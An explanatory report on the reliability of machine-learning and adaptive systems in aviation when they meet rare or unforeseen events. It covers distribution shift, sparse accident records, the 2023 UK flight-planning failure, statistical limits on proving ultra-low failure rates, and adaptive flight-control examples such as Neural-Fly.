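# Rare and unfamiliar events: how far AI systems trained on limited data can be trusted in aviation

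## What makes an event rare or new to a trained system

Artificial intelligence (AI) is entering many areas of aviation. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety regulator, lists assistance to flight crews and air traffic controllers, drone operations, the prediction of maintenance needs and the analysis of safety data. Many of these systems rely on machine learning, in which a program derives its behaviour from recorded examples instead of having engineers write out every rule. Emergencies make up a very small share of aviation's records, which cannot include events that have not yet happened. Developers often reply that adaptive or broadly trained systems cope with such events better than older software does. Judging that claim requires knowing what a trained system takes from its examples and what people mean by "rare", "new" and "adaptive".

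### How engineers fit a model, and what a test score covers

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Suppose engineers want a model that finds the runway in pictures from a camera on an aircraft's nose. They collect pictures and mark the runway in each. A training procedure then compares the model's answer with the marked one, measures the error and shifts the parameters slightly so that the error shrinks. It repeats this until the average error over the whole collection is small. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, write that average, the "empirical risk", as

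R = (1/n) × [L(f(x₁), y₁) + … + L(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

where f is the model, x₁ to xₙ are the inputs, y₁ to yₙ are the correct answers and L is the size of each error. An airline cares about a different quantity, the "true risk": the expected error over all the inputs that the model will meet in service. Nobody can calculate that directly, because nobody has those inputs yet. Engineers estimate it by keeping some examples out of training and measuring the error on them.

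The estimate is sound if the test inputs and the service inputs come from the same distribution, meaning that the same kinds of input occur in the same proportions. The measured average then approaches the true risk as the collection grows. If the distributions differ, collecting more data like the test inputs does not help. Another million daytime pictures would give a more precise estimate of the daytime error but leave the night-time error unknown. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) use the term "closed-world assumption" for the common premise that training, testing and operation all draw on one distribution. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input violates that premise because it is unlike the inputs the training data represent, so test results are weak evidence of how the system will respond to it. Engineers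 say that a model generalises when it maintains its performance on inputs they did not use in training. A test set from the same collection as the training data measures generalisation only within that collection.

A model can handle rare events badly even when the premise holds. If ten of 100,000 recorded approaches involve windshear, a sudden change of wind speed or direction, a model that gets all ten wrong and everything else right is still 99.99% accurate. Training minimises the average error across all the approaches, so those ten have very little influence on the parameters.

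Hodge and colleagues distinguish inputs outside a system's operational design domain (ODD), the stated set of conditions for which its designers built it, from inputs inside the ODD that the model may still handle badly. Their example is a car's traffic-sign detector built for Europe. A Chinese sign lies outside its ODD. A European sign that appears in only a few training pictures lies inside, but the model may never learn it. The training settings that gave the best overall score may also leave the model unable to recognise some signs inside the ODD.

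### Three kinds of unfamiliar event

Loss of control in flight is a leading cause of deaths in airline accidents, but IATA (2026), the trade association of more than 370 airlines, counted no such accident in 2025, only the second year without one, after 2020. This event is rare in the strict sense because its kind is known but the training data hold few or no examples of it. Designers can still describe it, simulate it, write a rule for it and test for it.

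A new combination of familiar conditions is harder to prepare for. An airline's records may contain thousands of landings with a tailwind, thousands on wet runways and a fair number with a thrust reverser (the device that turns engine thrust forward to slow the aircraft) not working, but none with all three. Twenty such conditions, each present or absent, give more than a million combinations. Most are harmless, but a model trained only on landings with one of the conditions at a time has no evidence of how they interact.

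Other events are new because nobody anticipated them. In January 2008 a Boeing 777 on approach to London Heathrow lost thrust on both engines and came down short of the runway. Ice had built up inside the fuel system, broken loose and restricted the flow of fuel to the engines. Certification rules did not cover this risk because nobody had recognised it, so engineers could not have asked for data on it or put it in a test plan. Examples of such events are available only in hindsight.

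Novel events include both unforeseen combinations and wholly unforeseen events. Whether an event is rare or novel depends partly on who knew about it. A hazard the industry has known about for decades is still novel to a particular system if the system's data does not include it and the designers did not account for it.

### Changed inputs and changed answers

A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which engineers collected the data and those in which operators use the system. Its two forms need different defences.

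In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct answer to any given input stays the same (p(x) changes and p(y|x) does not). At night, for example, the runway camera's pictures are darker, but the correct label for a runway is the same. Hodge and colleagues list other causes, including a blurred camera, a worn mounting that vibrates, more rain or fog than the designers expected, and a software module written for Celsius that receives Fahrenheit.

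In a concept shift, the correct answer for a given input changes although the inputs look the same as before, so p(y|x) changes while p(x) does not. For example, a model may have learned from last year's traffic to suggest routes when a government closes a block of airspace because of a new conflict. The aircraft, its position and the weather all resemble the training data, but a route that was good yesterday is now dangerous. A check that compares new inputs with the training data could flag an unusually dark picture, but it would not flag the route request unless the closure itself was one of the inputs.

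Interference with satellite navigation can produce either form. Jamming drowns out the signal, so the input is missing or visibly degraded. Spoofing supplies a false signal, and the aircraft's receiver may then report a wrong position that looks entirely normal. According to IATA, reported jamming was 67% higher in 2025 than in 2023, and reported spoofing was 193% higher. Some of that rise may reflect better reporting, but a model trained on navigation data from before 2023 would have had far fewer examples of either.

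### Why aviation records are thin

Aviation produces enormous amounts of data about flights on which nothing went wrong, but very little about accidents. IATA recorded 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, or 1.32 per million, compared with an average of 1.27 for 2021–2025. Eight of the 51 were fatal. The rate of fatal accidents fell from one per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025, and as accidents become rarer, a system has fewer examples to learn from.

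These counts include only accidents, so they omit emergencies that the crew resolves without serious damage. IATA's definition covers commercial flights by aircraft of at least 5,700 kg, excluding test flights and maintenance check flights. It generally requires a death or major damage whose repair costs more than US$1 million or 10% of the aircraft's insured reserve value, whichever is lower. IATA has not adjusted the dollar threshold for inflation since 2005, so milder events count as accidents now than twenty years ago.

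The 51 accidents also differed from one another, so a system that had learned thoroughly from one would not necessarily be prepared for the next. The most common types were tail strikes, landing-gear events, runway excursions (aircraft leaving the runway) and damage on the ground. Thirty-six involved jets and fifteen involved turboprops. If an engineer divides them by type of event, aircraft and region, most groups contain only a few cases or none, and the statistics fluctuate widely. The turboprop accident rate for airlines of the Commonwealth of Independent States rose from zero in 2024 to 64.86 per million flights in 2025 because of four accidents. Two accidents, Air India flight 171 and PSA Airlines flight 5342, accounted for over 77% of all deaths on board in 2025.

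Many accidents are also poorly documented. An accident is most useful for training when someone has established what happened and why, but only 63% of the investigations from 2019 to 2023 ended in a report completed in line with international obligations. The share was 81% in the Commonwealth of Independent States. It was lowest in Africa, at 19%, and Africa also had the most accidents per flight in 2025.

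More recordings alone do not close the gap. *AviationLMM* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from staff of China Southern Airlines and its digital subsidiary, cites a public collection with thousands of hours of air traffic control radio. The collection helps speech recognition considerably, but it lacks notes linking what people said to radar tracks or aircraft sensor data during particular events. A model would need those notes to learn how an emergency unfolds.

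### What "adaptive" can mean

Discussions of unfamiliar events cover four kinds of system, and people call all of them "adaptive" except the frozen model.

| Kind of system | What happens to its parameters in service | What it can draw on when an unfamiliar event occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | Nothing, until a newly approved version replaces it | Its original training data |
| Periodically retrained model | Nothing between versions; engineers retrain it at intervals | The original data and whatever they have added since |
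| Adaptive system | The system changes them itself in response to what it meets | Training data and its experience in operation, up to that moment |
| Broadly trained system | Usually nothing | Simulated data, or data from far beyond its task |

A periodically retrained model stays fixed between updates. It can improve its handling of an event only after someone has recorded and labelled the event and the operator has brought a new version into service. This delay can be long, because accident investigations routinely take more than a year. Retraining also does not help the first crew to meet the event.

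An adaptive system in the strict sense could in principle respond during the event, but it would need a signal, early enough to act on, that its current behaviour is wrong. As it adapts, it also moves away from the version its developers tested.

A broadly trained system relies instead on the assumption that an event missing from aviation's records will resemble something in a much larger body of material. One example is AviationLMM, a proposed model that would take in radio calls, video, still images, text, sensor readings and radar tracks. Its designers would train it on labelled incidents, unlabelled logs and synthetic data that fill in rare events. Li and colleagues, who proposed it, argue that today's single-purpose systems limit "adaptability", although the breadth they have in mind comes mostly from training and much less from learning in flight. The proposal contains a design and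 a research agenda but no test results yet, so it is not evidence that the assumption holds.

A buyer told that a product is adaptive should ask when its parameters change, who changes them, and what data the changes are based on.

### The baseline: conventional software fails too

The developers' claim compares trained systems with older software, whose programmers wrote the rules by hand. Such software also fails on inputs that nobody foresaw. The best-documented recent case is the breakdown of the UK's flight-planning system on 28 August 2023. An independent panel examined it for the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), the national regulator. The CAA's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) describes the sequence of events.

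That morning the system received the plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The plan complied with international rules. Eurocontrol, which distributes flight plans in Europe, had added extra waypoints (named positions along a route), as it routinely does. The UK software had to work out where the aircraft would enter and leave UK airspace. It found the entry point, then searched for an exit point that also appeared in the airline's original plan. The first two candidates did not. The next was DVL, the code for Deauville in France. The original plan also contained DVL, but there it meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota, which the aircraft would pass long before it came near Britain.

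The software had now constructed a flight that left UK airspace before entering it. It raised a critical error and disconnected itself, as its designers intended, so that no corrupt data would reach controllers. The backup ran the same software, received the same plan and also disconnected itself, so both had shut down within about 20 seconds. Staff then entered plans by hand, and capacity fell from a typical 800 plans an hour at busy times to about 60. Automatic processing resumed after about six hours. The disruption affected more than 700,000 people, though nobody reported a safety incident as a direct result.

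NATS, the company that runs the system, investigated the failure and found that it would not have happened if any one of six attributes of the plan had been missing. None of the more than 15 million plans the software had processed since 2018 had combined all six. The project team had also tested the software on large volumes of historic and simulated plans before it went into service. NATS concluded that the combination would have been extremely difficult to predict and that testing every combination was not feasible.

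The panel is more critical, and its account seems the stronger of the two. Duplicate waypoint names are a known problem, with an estimated 3,000 or more worldwide. NATS had specified how the software should handle them, but the supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, missed that logic when it wrote the code. According to a July 2024 addendum, the original 2018 version also had a separate check that would have set the problem flight plan aside for manual handling and continued processing the rest. A 2021 rewrite left out this check. The designers had therefore foreseen the hazard, and only the combination that exposed the missing code was unexpected.

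Fifteen million correct results did not reveal this fault, and there is no obvious reason to expect such a record to reveal more about a learned system. The old software even had two advantages. It checked whether its own result was plausible and stopped when it was not, whereas a learned model will ordinarily return some answer to any input unless engineers build in such a check. Engineers could also trace the fault to particular missing logic and repair it. As EASA points out, a learned system's behaviour may be hard to describe fully through requirements and cannot be separated from the data and learning process that produced it. Repairing such a system may mean new data, new training and new tests. A learned system might still have recognised that a flight nearing the English Channel was not about to pass over North Dakota, but the inquiries did not examine that possibility, and a developer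 who claimed it would have to demonstrate it.

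## Working out how much past data can prove

The UK flight-planning system had processed more than 15 million plans before one stopped it. A system that fails on average once in five million plans still has about a 5% chance of processing 15 million without a failure, so this record is weaker evidence of reliability than it sounds. Aviation's strictest safety targets are far more demanding than one failure in five million, and the same kind of calculation shows how little a failure-free record can prove about whether a system meets them.

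### The target of one failure in a billion hours

The more serious a failure's consequences, the less likely regulators allow it to be. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular on large aircraft from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), defines a catastrophic failure condition as one that would cause multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The average probability of such a condition should be "on the order of" 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) per flight hour or less.

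The number dates from the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. The British authority estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours and that faults in aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them. It therefore wanted system faults to cause fewer than one severe accident in ten million hours. It was impractical to check that total against every hazard, so the authority assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, which is one in a billion flight hours.

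The target is therefore a way to divide a risk budget. The FAA states that its values are not accident-rate goals and that meeting them is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can occur. As a rule, no single failure may be catastrophic, however unlikely. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that at 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years has about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure.

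### The rule of three

Suppose a component has an unknown probability p of failing in any one hour, and that the hours are independent of one another. The chance of n hours without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−np) when p is small. An engineer who has seen no failures can ask how large p could be before such a record became implausible. If "implausible" means a chance of less than 5%, the limit is where

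e^(−np) = 0.05, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n

If a system has no failures in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure probability is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Three hundred trials without a failure therefore support only the claim that the probability is below about 1%.

To support 10⁻⁹ per hour, the component needs about 3 billion hours without a failure. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 100 years to accumulate them. One failure during that time would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. The less severe classes in the FAA's circular are easier to support:

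| Class of failure | Target per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for 10 test aircraft | Time for a fleet of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major (significant loss of safety margin) | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 10 years | 4 days |
| Hazardous (large loss of safety margin) | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 1,000 years | 1 year |
| Catastrophic (multiple deaths) | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 100,000 years | 100 years |

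The last column is available only after the product is in service, when passengers are already exposed to the risk.

Two papers from 1993 made this argument about conventional software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli set a target failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission. They calculated that 10,000 copies failing at that rate and running continuously would take about 114 years on average to produce one failure. They also tried a shortcut, measuring how quickly a program improves as programmers remove its bugs and then extrapolating. For six experimental programs, finding the last bug that had to be removed to meet the target would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

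Littlewood and Strigini used Bayesian statistics, which combines an observer's prior beliefs with test results. An observer with no prior knowledge who has watched a program run for t hours without failure should give it a 50% chance of running for another t hours without failure. To conclude that the median time to the next failure is a billion hours, that observer therefore needs to see the program run for a billion hours without failure.

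The assumptions behind these figures mostly favour the developer. Ten thousand copies of a frozen model share every weakness, and many of them fly the same routes through the same weather. A thousand landings at one airport on one clear day provide far less evidence than a thousand independent tests. The figures also assume that someone notices every failure. If a model misreads a runway while the pilot is flying by hand, the operator may log the hour as failure-free.

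### Prior evidence, redundancy and looser targets

One answer developers can give to this arithmetic is that nobody starts from ignorance, because the same team may have built reliable systems with the same methods before. Littlewood and Strigini calculated how much such a record proves. If all n earlier products met the requirement and the observer knows nothing else, the probability that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, there is still a one in twelve chance that the new product falls short. This calculation also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones and that somebody established that the old ones met the requirement.

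Expert judgement has a related limit. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) starts from the premise that an expert can rarely be certain of a safety claim. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that a component fails at most once in a billion uses, but cannot say how bad it would be otherwise. In the worst case it would then fail every time, so the overall chance of failure on the next use could be about 1%. Nearly all of that 1% comes from the expert's doubt, and stronger evidence would have to reduce the doubt enormously to bring the overall figure close to one in a billion.

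Redundancy helps much less if programs tend to fail together. Suppose three separately written programs vote once a second, and each is wrong once in a million votes. Butler and Finelli calculate that the chance of two erring together is about 10⁻⁸ per hour if their errors are independent, but could be anything up to about 1% per hour if the errors tend to coincide. They cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who had 27 versions of one program written and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict, partly because some inputs are hard for everybody. Testing cannot rule out such coincidences at the level that matters. If two versions failed together once in ten million hours, a century of continuous testing would probably not reveal it.

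Diverse versions still improve reliability, though by less than multiplying their failure probabilities suggests. The problem is, if anything, clearer for learned systems, because two neural networks with different designs may be trained on the same records. Any events missing from those records are missing from both networks' training, so an engineer has no reason to assume the networks will fail independently on those events.

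The most promising approach is to rely less on the learned component by designing the aircraft so that this component's failure alone cannot cause a catastrophe. Littlewood and Strigini cite draft guidance for the UK nuclear industry under which a safety case could never assume that critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Separate safety mechanisms had to provide any further reliability the system needed. About 30,000 representative demands without a failure would support the once-in-10,000 figure. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

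A fleet of 100 aircraft can fly enough hours in a year to show that a component meets a target of 10⁻⁵ failures per hour. But with this looser target, engineers must show that the other mechanisms still work when the learned component fails. If fog blinds both the runway camera and the device that checks it, their failures are not independent, so engineers cannot simply multiply the two failure probabilities.

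Simulation can shorten the test, because a fast computer can run through years of operation in days. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, accept that cheap computing has made much longer tests feasible. They add that the doubt then shifts to the test set-up, for instance to whether it can be trusted to judge automatically which answers are right. They still consider their original message valid, but deny having set any fixed numerical limit on what engineers can demonstrate.

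In practice, aviation regulators do not require statistical proof for complex software. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of such systems may be impossible and allows "development assurance" instead. This is planned, systematic work to find and correct errors in the requirements, design and code, with more rigour where a failure would be worse. Littlewood and Strigini objected in 1993 that regulators using this approach require a very low failure probability but accept evidence that cannot demonstrate it. In 2011 they complained that the industry still had little hard data on how well the recommended practices work.

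The objection is logically sound, but the FAA can reply that decades of service have shown the resulting level of safety to be acceptable. However, that record comes from fail-safe aircraft with conventionally developed software, and the developer of a learned system cannot simply assume that it applies. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year research project, finds that it is still uncertain how to certify such systems and recommends new standards written for AI.

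### How an average hides rare failures

Whether an average score reveals a weakness on rare inputs depends on the size of the test. Suppose a model errs on 0.1% of familiar inputs and on half of all rare ones, and that one input in 10,000 is rare. Its overall error is

0.9999 × 0.001 + 0.0001 × 0.5 ≈ 0.00105

A model that handled rare inputs as well as familiar ones would have an error rate of 0.001. On a test of 100,000 inputs, the two models would make about 105 and 100 errors. Chance alone moves such a count by about ten in either direction, so a buyer could not tell the models apart by their scores. The test would need about 1.6 million inputs for the difference to reach even twice the chance variation.

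Reporting the error on rare inputs separately would help, but a random sample of 100,000 inputs contains only about ten rare ones. By the rule of three, showing that the error rate on rare inputs is below 1% requires testing 300 of them with no mistakes, and a random sample would need about three million inputs to include that many. Engineers can avoid collecting so much data by deliberately seeking out rare cases. This works for events they can name in advance, such as windshear or a burst tyre.

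### Events the record does not contain

An event can also be missing from the data altogether. If it happens once in a million flights, the chance that 500,000 recorded flights contain no example is

(1 − 0.000001)^500,000 ≈ e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.61

An event that occurs once per million flights is more likely to be missing from the archive than in it. The archive would need three million flights for a 95% chance of containing at least one example, and one example is far too few to train or test on. This rate is not extreme, since accidents of all kinds combined are only slightly more frequent.

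This calculation needs the event's frequency, which nobody knows for an event nobody has thought of. The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, gives a partial way round the problem. It estimates the probability that the next observation will belong to a type not yet in the data:

P(new type) ≈ N₁/N

The fraction N₁/N estimates the probability that the next observation will be of a type not yet seen, where N is the number of observations and N₁ is the number of types that occur exactly once. The estimate treats a record removed at random as if it were the next observation. That record's type would be new to the remaining records only if it was the sole example of its type, which is true of N₁ of the N records.

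Suppose an airline's archive of 500,000 flights contains 50 emergencies, 30 of which are of a kind that appears only once. The estimated chance that the next flight will have a kind of emergency not in the archive is 30/500,000, or 60 in a million. The estimated chance that the next emergency will be of a kind not in the archive is 30/50, or 60%.

A hypothetical example shows that the estimate works as it should. If there were exactly 100 kinds of emergency, each occurring once in a million flights, an archive of this size, 500,000 flights, would on average contain 50 emergencies and 30 kinds seen only once. The 61 kinds missing from the archive would together occur 61 times per million flights. Without knowing how many kinds exist, the analyst would divide 30 by 500,000 and estimate 60 per million.

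The estimate depends on how finely the analyst sorts events, because someone who files every winter problem under "bad weather" will count fewer one-offs. It gives the total probability of unseen kinds of event, but not what they are or how severe they would be. It also assumes that the future will resemble the period the archive covers, so an estimate from older data would not have accounted for the growth in satellite-navigation spoofing since 2023. Within those limits, the number of one-off events in a developer's training data is informative and easy for a buyer to request.

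### Generalisation bounds

Engineers would also like a guarantee about a model's overall error in service. A generalisation bound is an upper limit, with a stated level of confidence, on the gap between the error they measured and the true error. The simplest comes from Hoeffding's inequality. If each error lies between 0 and 1 and the n test inputs are independent, then

P(|measured error − true error| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

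For a gap ε of 0.001 at 95% confidence, the right-hand side must equal 0.05. Solving for n gives ln(40)/(2 × 0.001²), or about 1.84 million independent samples. Because n is inversely proportional to ε², a gap of 0.01 needs only about 18,400 samples, while a gap of 10⁻⁹ would need about 1.84 × 10¹⁸.

Independent samples are hard to get from video because neighbouring frames are almost identical. At 30 frames a second, 1.84 million pictures from a runway camera amount to only 17 hours of video. Engineers who count frames instead of separate approaches will greatly overstate their evidence.

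The formula also assumes that developers chose the model before looking at the test results. If they try 1,000 models on the same test set and keep the best, the same guarantee needs about 5.3 million samples, because one of the 1,000 may have scored well by luck. Bounds calculated from the training data must allow for everything the model could have learned, and are often too loose to be useful for large networks.

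EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight-control software based on machine learning, explored how to use such guarantees. Their first project, in 2019–2020, used a visual landing aid as its example, and the second used a camera system that detects other aircraft. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting process, in which engineers test the model they have selected, then pass the performance guarantees and the failure cases they found to the safety assessment of the whole aircraft system. That assessment also takes account of runtime monitoring and of filtering that combines the network's successive outputs. According to the report, evaluating several models on the test set can invalidate the guarantees unless engineers control it carefully.

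EASA later commissioned a wider review from Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. The resulting report, the MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), extends the earlier survey of bounds and lists misunderstanding them as a common pitfall. Some measures based on the size of a network's parameters correlate negatively with generalisation, so a model that looks better on such a measure may do worse on new data. The project's performance goals were far less strict than 10⁻⁹: a 10% word error rate for transcribing air traffic control speech and 95% accuracy for detecting damage to aircraft. Engineers can verify figures like these with a feasible amount of data, but a component that errs so often needs the rest of the system to catch its mistakes.

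All these guarantees lapse under distribution shift. Cima and colleagues call it an essential prerequisite that inputs in service fit the distribution identified during development. The reason is visible in the algebra. Suppose a test supports an error of at most 0.002, and a share s of the inputs in service comes from conditions that the test did not cover. The model might be wrong on every one of those, so the most that anyone can guarantee is

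error in service ≤ (1 − s) × 0.002 + s

If one input in ten is unfamiliar, the upper limit on the error rises from 0.2% to about 10%. The actual error may be much lower, but the test can't show that. For catastrophic failures, either the dangerous unfamiliar situations must arise less than about once in a billion hours, or something other than the model must handle them.

### Why each update weakens the earlier evidence

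A failure-free record is evidence only about the version of the software that produced it. For example, the plans that the UK flight-planning system processed before its 2021 rewrite were evidence about the software that the rewrite replaced.

Littlewood and Strigini point out that an attempt to fix a fault may introduce a new one, and that nothing limits how much worse the new fault could be. They see no way to gain high confidence in the fix except by running the new version for a long time without a failure. They also cite evidence that some large programs eventually reach a point where another fix is as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

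Engineers can keep some of the old evidence if they can show that a change affects only one isolated part of the system. This is difficult with a neural network because retraining can shift all its parameters at once. New examples of snow-covered runways may alter the model's answers on wet ones. The network may also change when engineers convert it to run on the aircraft's hardware. Cima and colleagues therefore consider it a fundamental requirement that performance guarantees still hold after the move from development computers to operational ones.

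Replaying old recordings through the new version reveals many cases that it gets wrong and the old version got right, but this cannot fully replace flying hours. The recordings have the same gaps as before, and if the system steers the aircraft, a different answer would have led to a different flight from the one recorded. The recordings also become less useful as an independent test each time engineers adjust the model in response to the results.

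The pace of updates limits what operating experience can establish. The fleet of 10,000 aircraft flies about 2.5 million hours a month. If the developer issues a new version every month and carries no evidence over, a month without failures supports a claim that the failure rate is below about 1.2 per million hours. Even after ten years without failures, the claim for the current version would be no stronger. To claim a lower rate, the developer must argue that the versions are alike in the respects that matter, and must justify that argument for each update. The problem is most acute for adaptive systems, because the version in use at a given moment may have no operating record.

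## Judging systems that adjust themselves during operation

The developer of an adaptive system can use little of its past operating record as evidence, whereas a frozen system's record would support it. However, an adaptive system can respond while an event is happening. A controller that measures the aircraft's motion and corrects errors in it doesn't need an earlier example of what caused them. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes make this claim in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* about a system that NASA flew on a modified F-15, which adapts based on errors in the aircraft's response.

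The developers' best argument about unfamiliar events is that the possible causes of trouble are endless, but an aircraft can only rotate about three axes and accelerate in three directions. Ice, a bird strike and a jammed control surface may all appear as the same shortfall in roll rate, and one correction may deal with all of them. Barari and Barari (2025), in *Continual Learning Models in Aviation Systems*, extend the argument to maintenance and routing systems, which they think must keep learning after deployment to remain effective as new aircraft, regions and failure modes appear.

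### Correcting an effect without knowing its cause

Engineers call the standard method model-reference adaptive control. *Adaptive Control* (Lavretsky, 2024), a lecture course by a Boeing engineer, starts with systems that have a single changing quantity, such as roll rate.

Suppose the pilot commands a roll rate r, and the controller moves the ailerons (the wing surfaces that roll the aircraft) in proportion to k × r, where k is an adjustable gain. The actual roll rate p, in degrees per second, follows

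rate of change of p = −2p + 2λkr

The first term is the air's resistance to rolling. λ is the effectiveness of the ailerons, which is 1 when they work normally and 0.5 when they have lost half their effect. The controller has no measurement of λ.

The engineer first writes a reference model, which describes how a healthy aircraft should respond:

rate of change of p_ref = −2p_ref + 2r

The controller runs this model alongside the real aircraft and calculates the tracking error, e = p − p_ref. An update law then changes the gain:

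rate of change of k = −γer

where γ sets the speed of adaptation. If the aircraft rolls too slowly to the right during a command to roll right, e is negative and r is positive, so k rises and the ailerons move further.

The engineer must also show that these adjustments cannot run away. The usual proof combines the tracking error and the error in the gain into one quantity. Here the ideal gain is 1/λ, and the quantity is

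V = e²/2 + (λ/γ)(k − 1/λ)²

By the equations above, V changes at a rate of −2e², which is never positive. V therefore cannot grow, so e and k stay bounded. With a steady command, the tracking error shrinks to zero.

Suppose the aircraft is rolling steadily at 10 degrees per second when the ailerons lose half their effect, and γ is 0.01. The solution is then p = 10 − 10te^(−t), with t in seconds:

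| Time after the failure | Gain k | Roll rate with adaptation | Roll rate without adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 1.00 | 10.0°/s | 10.0°/s |
| 1 s | 1.26 | 6.3°/s | 5.7°/s |
| 2 s | 1.59 | 7.3°/s | 5.1°/s |
| 5 s | 1.96 | 9.7°/s | 5.0°/s |

After five seconds, the controller has recovered almost all of the roll rate without any data on damaged ailerons. This is an advantage over a fixed gain, but it depends on several assumptions that an unfamiliar event could violate.

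The ailerons must still push in the expected direction. If a maintenance error has reversed them, λ is negative, the proof no longer holds and the update law makes the error worse. The ailerons must also have enough travel left. If the original command used 30% of their travel, a loss of half their effect requires 60%, but a loss of 80% requires 150%, which is impossible. The controller also does not adapt to the damage while r is zero, so an aircraft flying straight and level may have a serious fault that stays hidden until the next turn.

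Adapting faster, by raising γ to 0.25, reduces the largest shortfall from 3.7 to 1.5 degrees per second, but the roll rate then oscillates about every 1.3 seconds before settling. The equations so far assume that the ailerons respond instantly. If they respond with a time constant of a tenth of a second, the oscillation grows. The slower setting has the same problem at a command of 50 degrees per second, because the command enters both the control law and the update law. A controller that was stable in gentle test manoeuvres may therefore become unstable in an emergency, when the pilot makes larger inputs. Guarantees for more advanced designs also come with conditions. Jang, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive control of time-varying systems with gain-scheduling*, prove that their system's responses stay within bounds if the commands vary slowly enough.

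### What learned features can correct

A single gain cannot describe the force of wind on a drone, which changes with the drone's speed and attitude. O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, divided the problem into a part that a neural network learns before the flight and a much smaller part that the controller adjusts during it:

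disturbing force ≈ φ(x) × a

Here x is the drone's state. The network φ turns that state into a set of features, which are basic patterns of force, and the coefficients a determine how much of each pattern the controller adds. The network is frozen in flight, and the update law changes only the coefficients, using the tracking error and the error in the predicted force. A third term continually pulls the coefficients back towards zero. O'Connell and colleagues decided against adapting the whole network because a small onboard computer could not do so as fast as the control loop runs, and because unpredictable outputs could make the drone unstable.

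The team trained the network on only twelve minutes of flight, two minutes in each of six steady winds from 0 to 6.1 metres per second. During training, a second network learned to predict the wind from the features, and the procedure penalised features that made this prediction easy. This kept what all the winds have in common in the features and moved information about the particular wind into the coefficients, which the controller can change.

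The adaptive part of the controller can correct only disturbances that some combination of its features can reproduce. Suppose there are two features, one proportional to the drone's speed and the other to its square. If the drone is hovering when something heavy lands on it, both features are zero. No choice of coefficients produces any lift, so the adaptive part cannot compensate for the weight, however long it adapts. The ordinary feedback still resists the disturbance but may leave the drone too low.

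O'Connell and colleagues prove a general version of this limit. In the long run, the tracking error falls within a bound with three parts: the force that the features cannot express, the noise in the force measurement, and a part that depends on the coefficients and how fast they need to change. They also prove that a large enough network could represent any smooth disturbance of a broad mathematical class, but this doesn't establish that training on twelve minutes of flight in steady wind will produce such a network.

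### How far the drone tests went beyond the training data

The team flew a 2.6 kg drone round a figure of eight in a wind tunnel. They compared Neural-Fly with a conventional controller and with INDI, an adaptive method that estimates the disturbing force directly and uses no learned features. The mean distances from the intended path, in centimetres, were:

| Wind | Within the trained range? | Conventional | INDI | Neural-Fly |
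|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still air | Yes | 10.8 | 6.3 | 2.9 |
| 4.2 m/s | Yes | 9.9 | 5.9 | 3.7 |
| 8.5 m/s | No | 14.7 | 8.2 | 5.3 |
| 12.1 m/s | No | 21.6 | 10.1 | 8.7 |
| Varying, 6.1–10.9 m/s | No | 28.2 | 10.3 | 6.9 |

Neural-Fly was the most accurate in every wind tested, including one twice as strong as any in its training data. This is good evidence that it generalises to stronger wind. Features learned from the data of a different drone, about half as heavy, worked almost as well, with a mean error of 9.4 cm in the strongest wind.

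However, the advantage of the learned features shrank outside the trained range. Neural-Fly's error was 54% lower than INDI's in still air, 35% lower at 8.5 metres per second and 14% lower at 12.1. In the strongest steady wind, most of Neural-Fly's improvement over the conventional controller came from adaptation itself, which INDI also provides.

The tests also covered a narrow kind of novelty. The strong winds were outside the training distribution, but the system was designed to handle wind. The varying wind rose and fell once every 6.28 seconds, the time the drone took to fly one lap, so the drone met much the same wind at the same point of each lap. The scores cover six laps after a warm-up lap and leave out the first seconds in a new wind, which would matter most in a sudden event. The flights through narrow gates and the outdoor flights took place in winds below 6.1 metres per second.

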